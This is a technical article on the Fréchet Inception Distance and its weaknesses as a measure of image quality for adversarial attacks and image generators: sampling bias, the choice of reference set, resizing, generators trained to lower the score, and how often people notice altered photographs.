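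A second attack raises the feature by 5 in one image out of every hundred and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean rises by 0.05, which adds 0.0025. The variance rises to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 = 1.2475, so the standard deviation becomes 1.117, which adds 0.0137. The total is again about 0.016.

A shift of 0.127 standard deviations might be invisible, while a shift of 5 might come from a second aircraft in the sky or a ruined licence plate. In a set of 1,000 photographs, the attack with the larger shift would leave ten pictures that a viewer might spot at once, yet both attacks would get the same FID score.

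FID also depends on whether the changes go in the same direction. If an attack raises the feature by 0.5 in every image, FID is 0.25. If it raises the feature by 0.5 in a random half of the images and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest, the mean does not change, the standard deviation rises to 1.118, and FID is only 0.014. Each image has changed by the same amount, but the score is about 18 times lower. An attack that leaves a similar trace on every image can therefore score much worse than one whose traces vary, even if both are equally easy to see.

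FID also penalises a lack of variety, because the standard deviations have to match, so a less varied set of images can score worse even if the individual images look better. Alfarra and colleagues attacked the latent codes of StyleGANv2, a face generator, under two settings. The setting that keeps the codes closer to their average, which limits variety, still produced convincing faces after the attack. The other produced faces with obvious artefacts but got the better FID.

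### Why small sets get higher scores

Two random sets of photographs from the same source rarely have exactly the same mean. FID squares the difference, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel. For one Gaussian feature with a variance of 1 and N images in each set, the difference in means adds 2/N to the score on average, and the difference in standard deviations adds about 1/N. With 1,000 images, that totals only 0.003, but FID uses 2,048 features and all the covariances between them, so chance differences add much more to the full score.

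FID's 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix has 2,098,176 distinct entries, but 1,000 images supply only 2,048,000 feature values to estimate them. A thousand points can vary in at most 999 independent directions, so the estimated matrix is singular and shows no variance in at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions. If the features were uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and the reference set were unlimited, the directions with no measured variance would alone add 1,049 to FID. Real features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the actual error is much smaller. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) say in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that a reliable estimate of the full matrix requires far more than 2,048 images.

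Bińkowski and colleagues measured the error by comparing the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, which come from the same source and should score close to 0. With 10,000 images, FID was still about 8.1 and falling. The table lists that result with two others for unaltered photographs.

| Unaltered photographs | Number of images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Test photographs used by Chen, Cheng and colleagues | 1,000 | 57.8 |
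| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | about 8.1 |
| ImageNet validation photographs, reported by Yang and colleagues | 50,000 | 1.68 |

The photographs and reference sets differ between the rows, so the number of images may not explain the whole gap. The untouched photographs scored 57.8, and the best attack in Chen, Cheng and colleagues' comparison scored 59.6, only 1.8 higher. The 1.68 in the last row is not the lowest possible score, since some generators score below it.

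FID can also miss differences between sets of images when the sets are small. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compares generated ImageNet images with real ones. FID clearly separated the two only with more than 2,000 images, while two other distances did so with fewer.

If the error were the same for every set, researchers could still rank attacks by using equal numbers of images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that it isn't. On average,

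FID from N images ≈ true FID + K/N,

where K depends on the generator. Chance errors in the means and covariances average out to zero, but their squares do not, and the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Suppose attack A has a true FID of 10 and a K of 40,000, while attack B has a true FID of 12 and a K of 20,000. With 5,000 images, A scores 18 and B scores 16, so B looks better. With 50,000 images, A scores 10.8 and B scores 12.4, which is the right order. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two generators with the same design that they had trained separately.

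Bińkowski and colleagues built an example with 2,048 artificial features that imitate Inception's. The true FID scores of two distributions were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the second, lower-scoring one was better. With 50,000 samples from each, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the ranking was wrong in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the ranking was right every time. Repeating the measurement with 50,000 samples would not have exposed the error, because the estimates varied very little between trials.

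FID tends to have a larger error for more varied sets of images, because their averages fluctuate more. This might explain why *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* found a higher FID between two sets of non-dog photographs than between dogs and non-dogs. It also means an attack could gain a small advantage by making its images more alike.

Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to extrapolate. They take 50,000 images, compute FID for 15 subsets of different sizes, plot the scores against 1/N, and extend the line to where 1/N is zero. Their method predicted the score for 100,000 images very accurately. They use at least 5,000 images for every point because scores from smaller sets are too noisy, so the 1,000 photographs in an attack paper would be too few for even one point.

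Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no formula for estimating FID from a fixed number of images gives the true value on average for every distribution. Their proof mixes two distributions, so that each image comes from the first with probability α and from the second with probability 1 − α. The average value of any estimate from n images is then a polynomial in α, because it adds up products of n such probabilities. FID contains the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of an expression in α and generally not a polynomial, so the average estimate can't equal the true FID for every α.

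### The kernel distance

Bińkowski and colleagues propose a distance that avoids this problem. It starts from the same 2,048 features but compares images in pairs, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature lists are:

k(x, y) = (x · y / 2048 + 1)³,

where x · y multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The kernel distance is

KD = average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets.

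If the two sets come from the same distribution, a pair from different sets is on average as similar as a pair from the same set, and the distance is 0.

Each of the three terms is an average over pairs. The average over a random sample of any size equals the true average in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that the calculation leaves out pairs of an image with itself, which would inflate the first two terms. An unbiased FID is impossible because FID takes the square root of an estimated quantity, which this calculation does not do. An unbiased estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance, whereas FID can only err upwards when the true distance is 0.

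In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the kernel distance was essentially 0 with 2,000 images, but FID was still large. For held-out photographs of bedrooms, FID was 2.49 and the kernel distance was 0.000.

The cube also makes the kernel sensitive to skewness, or how lopsided a distribution is. In the one-feature example, where the kernel is (xy + 1)³, the kernel distance is about 0.20 for the faint change to every image and about 2.2 for the glaring change to one image in a hundred, although both changes have the same FID. With 2,048 features, the gap could be larger or smaller, and other pairs of changes would have equal kernel distances. Like FID, the kernel distance is one number for the whole set and doesn't identify the images a viewer would notice.

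Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers have adopted the kernel distance because its estimates, though unbiased, vary relatively widely. A ranking of two attacks from a few hundred images could therefore be wrong by chance, but an average over many such tests would approach the right answer.

### What attack papers compare

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) lists FID, SSIM and LPIPS as measures of whether people can see an attack's changes. Its attack learns how to mix the results of existing pixel attacks and is tested on 1,000 images from each of three collections. The search itself uses SSIM, partly because FID from a small batch is noisy. The paper also reports an FID improvement of 5.7 over a rival attack, but even a full test set of 1,000 images has only about half as many images as FID has features. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*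 also computes FID from 1,000 photographs.

The meaning of an FID score depends on the reference set. Researchers compare an image generator's output with a large collection of photographs, because generated images have no originals. For an attack, they often use the unaltered originals as the reference. Identical sets then score exactly 0, however few images they contain, and most of the sampling error cancels because any peculiarity of the 1,000 photographs appears in both sets. The remaining error depends on how much the attack's changes vary from image to image.

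That makes the originals a good reference for measuring how far an attack has shifted a particular set. But the score isn't comparable with one computed against a separate reference set, where the same unaltered photographs might score 57.8. Using the originals as the reference might explain Zhao and colleagues' unusually low FID for their own attack. A paper that reports FID should therefore also report the FID of the unaltered photographs, computed with the same number of images and the same reference.

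The kernel distance needs an adjustment when altered images are compared with their own originals, because its unbiased estimate assumes that the two sets are independent. If an attack changed nothing, the comparison between the sets would include each photograph paired with an exact copy of itself, while the comparisons within the sets would not, so the estimate would be below zero. Leaving out the pairs that match each altered image with its own original fixes this, as long as the photographs are a random sample and the attack alters each one separately.

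Some papers may score only the images that fooled the victim model, so a lower success rate leaves fewer images to score. If one attack succeeds on 900 of 1,000 photographs and another on 400, and both papers use a separate reference, the K/N error is 2.25 times as large for the second attack, given the same K.

FID also depends on which photographs the attack succeeds on, if only the successes are scored. Imagine a feature that equals 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, and a reference set with 500 of each. The feature's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Suppose an attack succeeds on all the dogs but only a third of the other photographs, so dogs make up 75% of its successes. Even if the attack leaves the feature unchanged in every image, the successful set has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866. This change in the mix of photographs alone gives an FID of about 0.27,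 17 times the score of the faint change in the earlier example.

Counting every attempt creates another problem if an attack returns the original photograph whenever it fails. Raising the one feature by 0.5 in all images gives an FID of 0.25, but raising it by 0.5 in half of them gives only 0.063. An attack that fails half the time would then appear to have better quality, with an FID about four times lower. A fairer comparison uses only the photographs on which both attacks succeed, with their originals as the reference. Shirian and colleagues matched photographs in this way for LPIPS. But such a set may leave out the photographs that are hardest to attack, which might have the most visible changes.

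### Resizing and file formats

Resizing images before they reach Inception-v3 can also change FID. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, examined how software shrinks images to 299 by 299 pixels. When an image shrinks, each new pixel should average a wider area of the old image. Widely used FID programs instead averaged over a small area of fixed size, however much they shrank the image. This turned fine detail into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. In faces reduced from 1,024 pixels across, hair and glasses looked noisier, and Inception's features changed.

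The resizing method can change how speckle affects FID. If noise alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next, halving the image by averaging neighbouring pixels cancels the noise. Keeping every second pixel and discarding the rest can turn the noise into a uniform brightening of 8 steps, so FID would measure a change that is absent from the full-size picture. Parmar and colleagues note that, in the worst case, someone can hide a completely different image in a picture so that it appears only after careless resizing.

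Resizing may therefore affect attacks differently if they work at different resolutions. A 512 by 512 picture from Stable Diffusion has to be shrunk, while a 224 by 224 picture from a pixel attack has to be enlarged, which slightly blurs its speckle. Shrinking is riskier because it discards information. Parmar and colleagues, who mainly studied shrinking, recommend a filter that widens the more an image is shrunk, and they provide a standard program, clean-fid, that uses one.

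Saving images as JPEG files has a similar effect. The format discards detail that people are unlikely to miss, but the loss can change Inception's features substantially. Parmar and colleagues found that when a generator has learned from JPEG photographs, saving its output as JPEG can improve its FID a lot, because compression adds traces that the generator doesn't fully reproduce. If an attack paper saves the originals and the altered images in different formats, the effect on FID could be mistaken for damage from the attack. Compression might also weaken the adversarial changes, so a fair test measures both attack success and FID on the saved files.

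### When an attack on a classifier moves FID

Inception-v3 learned its features by sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examine how these classes influence FID. Inception-v3 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the same 2,048 features that FID uses, plus a constant. A feature that helps distinguish dog breeds is useful to the classifier even if it has nothing to do with how natural a picture looks. FID therefore depends partly on which objects a set of images contains and how Inception-v3 classifies them.

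This means an attack can't change Inception-v3's prediction without also changing the features used to compute FID. An attack directly affects FID if Inception-v3 is the victim model or the model used to develop the images. An attack developed on a different classifier does the same if its images also fool Inception-v3. If two attacks are equally hard to see, the one that fools more classifiers may therefore have a worse FID.

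Alfarra and colleagues raised the FID between ImageNet photographs and their altered versions to 7,929. When they halved the limit on pixel changes, to about 1.3 steps out of 255, FID still reached 3,013. On the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, FID reached 142 with the lower limit and 473 with the higher one. Their search altered one image at a time and never calculated FID.

Ordinary attacks are unlikely to have such an extreme effect, because they are designed only to cause a wrong answer, not to move the features as far as possible. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues' comparison, images from both pixel attacks had a much higher FID than the untouched photographs, but part of the increase could come from Inception's sensitivity to speckle that people would barely notice. Diffusion-based attacks remove much of their speckle through denoising, so their lower FID doesn't by itself show that people would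 find their images more natural.

FID can also be low for unrealistic images. Alfarra and colleagues obtained a very low FID for pictures of pure noise. An attacker who included Inception's features in the search could likewise lower FID without making the pictures look better.

Alfarra and colleagues propose replacing Inception-v3 with a version trained to resist small adversarial changes. The resulting score, R-FID, was harder to manipulate with pixel changes than FID and better at distinguishing generated images from real ones. It would suit adversarial images better, but it keeps the Fréchet formula, so it still needs large sets of images and can't distinguish a faint change in every image from an obvious change in a few.

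## Generated images that beat real photographs on FID

Several image generators now score better on FID than real photographs do. Attack papers often compute FID from too few images, but FID agrees poorly with human viewers even in studies of image generators, which can produce 50,000 images for a single test.

### A thousand people sort real images from fakes

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran what was then the largest human test of image generators. It covered 41 existing generators trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and LSUN-Bedroom. The 1,036 participants gave about 207,000 answers, with at least 25 people judging each generator. Participants saw one picture at a time and said whether it was real or generated, knowing that half were real. They practised on 40 pictures, then judged 200 more without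 a time limit, and learned the correct answer after each one.

The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so at 50% people do no better than guessing. The practice and feedback make the test strict, because participants can learn a generator's typical defects.

The table lists the eight bedroom generators in order of FID. A GAN is a generator that learns by competing against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. The third column uses the same formula as FID, but with features from DINOv2, a newer network.

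| Bedroom generator | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN (a GAN, despite its name) | 1.79 | 548 | 15% |
| ADM with dropout (diffusion) | 2.20 | 60 | 39% |
| Projected GAN | 2.23 | 636 | 14% |
| StyleGAN | 2.65 | 240 | 22% |
| Unleashing Transformers | 3.58 | 440 | 21% |
| iDDPM (diffusion) | 4.54 | 166 | 30% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 5.18 | 230 | 27% |
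| Consistency model | 8.27 | 429 | 16% |

ADM and Projected GAN have almost the same FID, but people trying to tell their images from real ones were wrong 39% of the time for ADM and 14% of the time for Projected GAN. By Blau and Michaeli's formula for an ideal observer, these error rates imply that the total variation distance between real and generated images is at least 0.22 for ADM and at least 0.72 for Projected GAN.

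Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on bedrooms, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, yet GANs often had a better FID. On faces, where the study included only one diffusion model, the two types had similar error rates. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric computed from Inception-v3's features correlated strongly with human error rate.

### New features, same formula

Stein and colleagues also tried other formulas, including the kernel distance and Chong and Forsyth's extrapolated FID. With features from the same network, they all ranked the generators almost identically. The kernel distance helps with small sets of images, but it can't correct for features that don't capture what people see.

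The researchers mapped which parts of a picture most affect the Fréchet distance to find out what the features respond to. With Inception-v3, these parts matched whatever ImageNet class the network had predicted. In portraits they were usually outside the face, and in pictures of bedrooms they were often a single object. ConvNeXt, a newer network also trained on class labels, behaved similarly.

DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images to produce matching representations of different views of the same image. Its maps covered the overall structure of a scene as well as the main objects. In the bedroom table, ranking the generators by DINOv2 distance gives the same order as ranking them by people's errors, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2.

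FID also improves with variety, which people can't judge from single pictures, so a generator of realistic but repetitive pictures could deserve a poor FID. When the researchers made a diffusion model called DiT follow its class labels more strictly, for example, people mistook its pictures for real more often, but the pictures became more alike and FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. Variety does not explain the general pattern, however. GigaGAN's pictures of each ImageNet class were less varied than those of most diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than most of them. The researchers also found that people were not calling unusual but real photographs fake.

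DINOv2 distance still doesn't fully match human judgement. On faces, people were wrong 25% of the time with a GAN called InsGen and 19% with a diffusion model, but InsGen's DINOv2 distance was almost twice as large (436 against 227). DreamSim, a group of networks tuned to match human judgements of image similarity, agreed well with the error rates except on ImageNet.

### Training a generator to lower its FID

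Researchers had long used FID to choose generators' designs and settings. Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimise it. Each training step normally uses a batch of about a thousand pictures, too few for a reliable covariance matrix, and computing gradients through 50,000 pictures at every step would take far too much computation. Their method, FD-loss, uses many pictures to estimate the Fréchet distance but computes gradients only for the newest ones.

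One version keeps a queue of features from the last 50,000 pictures. At each step, the generator produces 1,024 new pictures, whose features replace the oldest in the queue. The program computes the Fréchet distance for the whole queue, then works out how the new pictures should change to reduce it. The other version stores no individual features, only running averages:

μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch

M ← βM + (1 − β)M_batch

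Σ = M − μμᵀ

Here μ is the list of feature means, M holds the average products of pairs of features, and Σ is the covariance matrix. With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the average. From the photographs, the calculation uses only the feature means and covariances, which the team calculated once in advance.

Training a small generator on single batches worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. Using a queue of 50,000 features lowered it to 0.89, and using running averages lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 did worse than the smaller queue, at 1.22, because many of its features came from an outdated version of the generator. The largest generators reached 0.72, although they produce an image in one step instead of denoising it gradually.

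ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against its training photographs. Part of the generator's advantage over them is that it was trained to match the same means and covariances that FID uses. Generators trained in other ways also beat 1.68, though by less. BAR-L, for example, scores 1.01.

This training measures only how far the means and covariances of the whole set of generated pictures are from those of the photographs, not whether any particular picture looks right.

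### One generator, seven ways of training it

To compare results across networks, Yang and colleagues divide each distance by the one that real validation photographs get:

ratio = FD(generated, training photographs) / FD(validation photographs, training photographs)

A ratio of 1 means the generated set is as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs are. The summary score averages this ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images), and SigLIP and CLIP (both trained to match images with text).

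The table shows the same small generator after training on the features of different networks. Lower is better throughout.

| Features used in training | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
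| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 4.93 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP and Inception-v3 | 0.89 | 4.99 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Of the seven trained versions, the one trained on Inception-v3 has the lowest FID but the worst average ratio. The SigLIP version has more than twice the original generator's FID but less than half its average ratio. Yang and colleagues compared sample pictures themselves, without outside viewers, and found better object structure in the versions trained on newer networks than in the Inception-v3 version.

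Training another small generator, JiT-B, on Inception-v3 cut its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its average ratio from 15.65 to 22.48. In a deliberate stress test at 100 times the usual learning rate, a generator's FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, even though its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. Its average ratio rose to 50.66.

The average includes some of the networks used in training, which makes the versions trained on them look better. In the last row of the table, the average over the three networks not used in training is still 5.1, compared with 11.8 for the original generator, so most of the improvement carries over to those networks. The average also depends heavily on SigLIP and CLIP, which together account for about two thirds of the original generator's score, because real validation photographs are so close to the training photographs in their features that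 any other gap looks large by comparison.

Yang and colleagues say that the result depends on the choice of networks, and that the score still compares only means and covariances. They also believe that some visible flaws are missed by all six networks, and they do not offer the score as a replacement for human judgement. Nobody has calibrated the scale against viewers, so a ratio of 2 can't be taken to mean that a set looks half as realistic to a person.

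### People still preferred the photographs

Yang and colleagues then asked 17 participants to compare the pictures' visual fidelity, collecting 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, a participant saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. The researchers did not hand-pick the pictures. They hid where the pictures came from and randomised which grid was on the left. Participants could enlarge any picture.

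In some votes, people compared images from a generator before and after FD-loss training. Both versions started from the same random noise so that their images corresponded. People preferred the trained version for all three families of generator. The training used SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together, so the votes don't show whether people would also prefer a generator trained with Inception-v3 alone.

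In other votes, people chose between generated pictures and validation photographs. The generator that did best had an FID of 0.77, less than half the photographs' 1.68, and an average ratio of 1.89. People still chose the photographs more often, which matches the ranking by average ratio but not the ranking by FID.

Seventeen people is a small sample, and choosing the better of two grids differs from deciding whether one picture is real. Stein and colleagues had already objected to judging sets of images, because one bad picture can decide how people judge the whole set. With nine pictures to a grid, a generator that fails occasionally could lose many comparisons even if most of its pictures would pass as real on their own. This matters less when the question is whether a set of images matches photographs, since occasional failures are a real difference that may barely affect FID.

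### Adding visible noise to improve FID

In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found was clearly visible as fine speckle, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

They call this effect Fréchet hacking, and it also arises during ordinary training. While JiT-B trained on Inception-v3's features, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, but its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. The generator's Inception ratio was still improving after its images had stopped becoming more like photographs in CLIP's features.

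Their remedy is to add a network that changes during training. The generator adjusts its pictures to reduce the Fréchet distance in this network's features, and the network then adjusts its features to increase the distance again, so a flaw that it misses at one point may count later. The network could cheat by making all its features larger, because multiplying them by c multiplies the distance by c². To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rescale the features:

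ψ̄(x) = (ψ(x) − μ) Σ^(−½)

where ψ(x) is the list of features for image x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real photographs' features. After rescaling, the photographs always have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction, so enlarging all the features has no effect. In practice, the program estimates μ and Σ from recent batches, which makes the correction approximate. Without it, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69.

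The table compares the method with plain FD-loss. Both train on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE. The last two columns show the average ratio across the three networks left out of training.

| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, changing network added | Ratio on unused networks, FD-loss | Ratio on unused networks, changing network added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
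| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The network helps more when it changes during training. When Gao and colleagues added the same network to JiT-B's training but kept it fixed, FID rose to 1.62 and the ratio on unused networks rose to 8.71. The gain was much smaller for pMF-H, which was already close to the photographs. The team judged the results by these distances and by example pictures, not by human ratings, so the results show that the improvement extends to other networks but not how much of it a viewer would notice.

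### The same generator, scored against different photographs

FID also depends on the reference images. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps, and compared them with six image collections. More steps generally gave better pictures. As the pictures improved, FID fell against the two face collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but rose against ImageNet and two collections of captioned everyday photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. MJHQ-30K, whose images come from the generator Midjourney, was in between.

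"Better" here means a higher score from ImageReward, a network that predicts which generated images people will prefer. An image can be attractive without looking like a photograph. The experiment shows only that two automatic scores disagree, which is weaker evidence against FID than human participants' choices.

Lee and Pak attribute this to face collections being more compact than collections of everyday photographs. In their measurements, the distance from an image's features to those of its 80th nearest neighbour is typically about 10.6 for CelebA-HQ (faces) and 14.4 for COCO (everyday photographs). The two collections are almost the same size. They also measured effective rank, exp(−Σ p log p), where each p is one direction's share of the total variation. It was 1,220 for CelebA-HQ and 1,337 for COCO, out of a possible 2,048.

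FID mostly tracked precision (the share of generated images close to real ones) in a compact collection, but tracked recall (the share of real images with generated ones nearby) more closely in the spread-out collections. Extra denoising steps can therefore raise FID even as they improve each image, because the generated set covers fewer kinds of scene.

Feature spread accounted for 71% of the differences between collections in how FID responded to extra steps. That figure is fragile because it rests on only six collections, and the fit is imperfect. For example, MJHQ-30K is more spread out than COCO by the neighbour measure, but FID rose less clearly on it. The study also used only one generator, which may not imitate faces and street scenes equally well. In Lee and Pak's simple mathematical model, the reference collection changes how strongly FID responds to noise, but not the direction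 of the response.

The pattern also held with the kernel distance and with DINOv2 features. DINOv2 may therefore give misleading results when someone adjusts the settings of one generator, even though Stein and colleagues found that it ranks different generators much as people do.

### Applying these results to altered photographs

None of these experiments tested altered photographs. A generator creates the whole picture, so any part of it can look wrong, and there is no original to compare it with. An altered photograph keeps most of the real scene's composition and lighting. Human error rates for generated bedrooms therefore can't predict how often people would notice an attack's edits.

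The weakness of Inception-v3's features also affects FID scores in attack papers, which use the same network and formula. Gao and colleagues' noise pattern is the closest case, since it alters finished pictures as a pixel attack does. Such a pattern might make altered photographs score better than the originals when FID is computed against a separate reference set, but it could not do so when the originals are the reference.

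The conflict between quality and variety matters less for most attacks. An attack that slightly edits each of 1,000 photographs leaves the mix of scenes almost unchanged, provided that the researchers score every photograph and not just the successes. The conflict applies in full to attacks such as NatADiff, which generate a new picture from a class name.

It is less clear whether FID is also too harsh on diffusion-based attacks. Stein and colleagues compared diffusion models with GANs, whereas attack papers compare diffusion-based edits with pixel noise, and the diffusion-based edits already have the better FID. A DINOv2 distance would be a useful check on that ranking, but the evidence for DINOv2 comes from non-adversarial images. Adversarial noise might shift DINOv2's features much more than a viewer would expect, as it does with Inception-v3.

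## How often people notice altered photographs

How often people notice an alteration depends on the picture, how researchers show it, and what they ask, so viewers in one experiment may not mention an edit that is obvious in another.

### What noticing depends on

A viewer who can't see the original photograph has to judge the altered one against general knowledge of how scenes look. Having the original alongside helps, but viewers can still miss the change. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, review research on change blindness, in which people are slow to find a difference between two versions of a scene, or never find it, even when the two are side by side.

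Viewing time varies widely between experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each picture for one second, some other studies allowed a sixteenth of a second, and others set no limit. A brief view leaves little time to inspect more than a few parts of a picture.

Whether viewers expect alterations also matters. In *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (2026), participants saw faces that the researchers had changed in Photoshop. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything about the faces, only 19% mentioned editing. According to the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), telling people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their judgements.

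Two other conditions, how common people think altered pictures are and how serious a false alarm would be, affect their willingness to report an alteration more than their ability to see one.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is the share of altered photographs that people call altered. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered photographs that they call altered. Neither means much alone, since someone who calls every picture altered has a hit rate of 100%. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two:

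d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula comes from a model in which every picture gives the viewer some impression of oddness. The strength of this impression follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for unaltered pictures, and the same curve shifted up by d′ for altered ones. The viewer answers "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. If d′ is 0, the two curves coincide and the viewer can only guess.

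Suppose that Ana and Ben each judge 100 altered and 100 unaltered photographs:

| Viewer | Altered photographs called altered | Unaltered photographs called altered | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 |
| Ben | 45 | 5 | 70% | 1.52 |

They have the same accuracy, but Ben is better at telling altered photographs from unaltered ones. Ben loses points by rarely answering "altered", and would have scored 78% with a threshold midway between the two curves.

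A high threshold can be sensible. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, an ideal observer would set the threshold at

t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the number of unaltered photographs for each altered one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. Suppose that d′ is 1. If half of the photographs are altered and both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5 and the hit rate is 69%. If only one photograph in ten is altered, the threshold rises to 2.7 and the hit rate falls to 4.5%. The same thing happens if half are altered but a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss.

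Real viewers won't follow this formula exactly. Still, in many experiments half of the pictures are altered and there is no penalty for a false alarm, so the hit rates could greatly overstate how often people would object to an altered photograph in daily life.

### Ordinary edits, seen without the original

Nightingale and colleagues tested edits that anyone could make with photo software. In their first experiment, 707 people each judged ten photographs, five of them edited, with no time limit and without seeing the originals. They typically took about 30 seconds per photograph.

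The researchers made five versions of each edited scene. Two had physically plausible changes, either airbrushing (such as whiter teeth or fewer wrinkles) or an added or removed object. Two had implausible changes, either distorted geometry (such as a bridge whose top leans at the wrong angle) or shadows that don't fit the lighting. The fifth combined all four changes. Participants who said a photograph was edited then had to choose which of nine regions contained the change.

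The second experiment tested 659 people on new photographs, which one of the researchers had taken to rule out earlier edits. This time everyone had to choose one of 12 regions, even if they thought the photograph was genuine.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs called edited | 60% | 65% |
| Unedited photographs called edited | 28% | 42% |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.56 |
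| Edits located correctly | 45% | 56% |
| Correct locations expected from random choices | 24% | 17% |

The hit rate was higher in the second experiment, but people were worse at telling edited photographs from genuine ones. They were more likely to call both kinds edited, perhaps because the task made them search every picture for a change.

Recognising that a photograph is edited is also different from finding the edit. When shown an edited photograph in the second experiment, people said it was edited but chose the wrong region in 18% of cases. In another 10%, they said it was genuine but then chose the right region. Some of those correct choices must have been lucky, but people located far more edits than they would have by choosing at random.

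Nightingale and colleagues expected physically implausible edits to be easier to catch, because the evidence is in the picture. That was true in the first experiment, but in the second, people did better with added or removed objects than with wrong shadows or distorted geometry. Earlier research suggests that people accept shadows that are only roughly right. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven further experiments, in which detection improved with the size of the manipulation but remained poor.

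The amount of change was a better guide than physical plausibility to whether people noticed an edit. The 2017 study measured the change with Delta-E, the average difference in colour and lightness between the pixels of an edited photograph and its original. Across the 30 edited photographs in the second experiment, Delta-E correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who called the photograph edited. In the first experiment the correlation was only 0.34, possibly because JPEG compression had added noise to the measurements.

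Delta-E is a full-reference metric, yet it predicted the answers of people who never saw the originals. LPIPS, also a full-reference metric, might therefore be informative about such viewers too. But the 30 photographs came from only six scenes, and one version of each scene combined the other four edits, so a higher Delta-E could mean that there were more separate mistakes to find. Nightingale and colleagues also think that Delta-E is more useful for local edits than for changes to the whole image, and pixel attacks usually change the whole image.

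### Edits made by generative models

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a chosen region of a photograph with new content. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, showed 153 people one picture at a time and asked whether it was real or AI-edited. Some pictures came from standard inpainting, which passes the whole photograph through an encoder and decoder and so slightly changes the area outside the chosen region too. In others, the researchers restored the original pixels outside that region.

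People called 28.4% of the real photographs edited, compared with 63.8% of the standard edits and 56.2% of the edits with restored surroundings. For the standard edits, d′ is z(0.638) − z(0.284) = 0.35 + 0.57, or 0.92, and for the restored ones it is 0.73. So changes in the surroundings had helped people spot the edits. Attacks built on Stable Diffusion process the whole photograph in the same way, so they may leave a similar clue even where they don't change the content.

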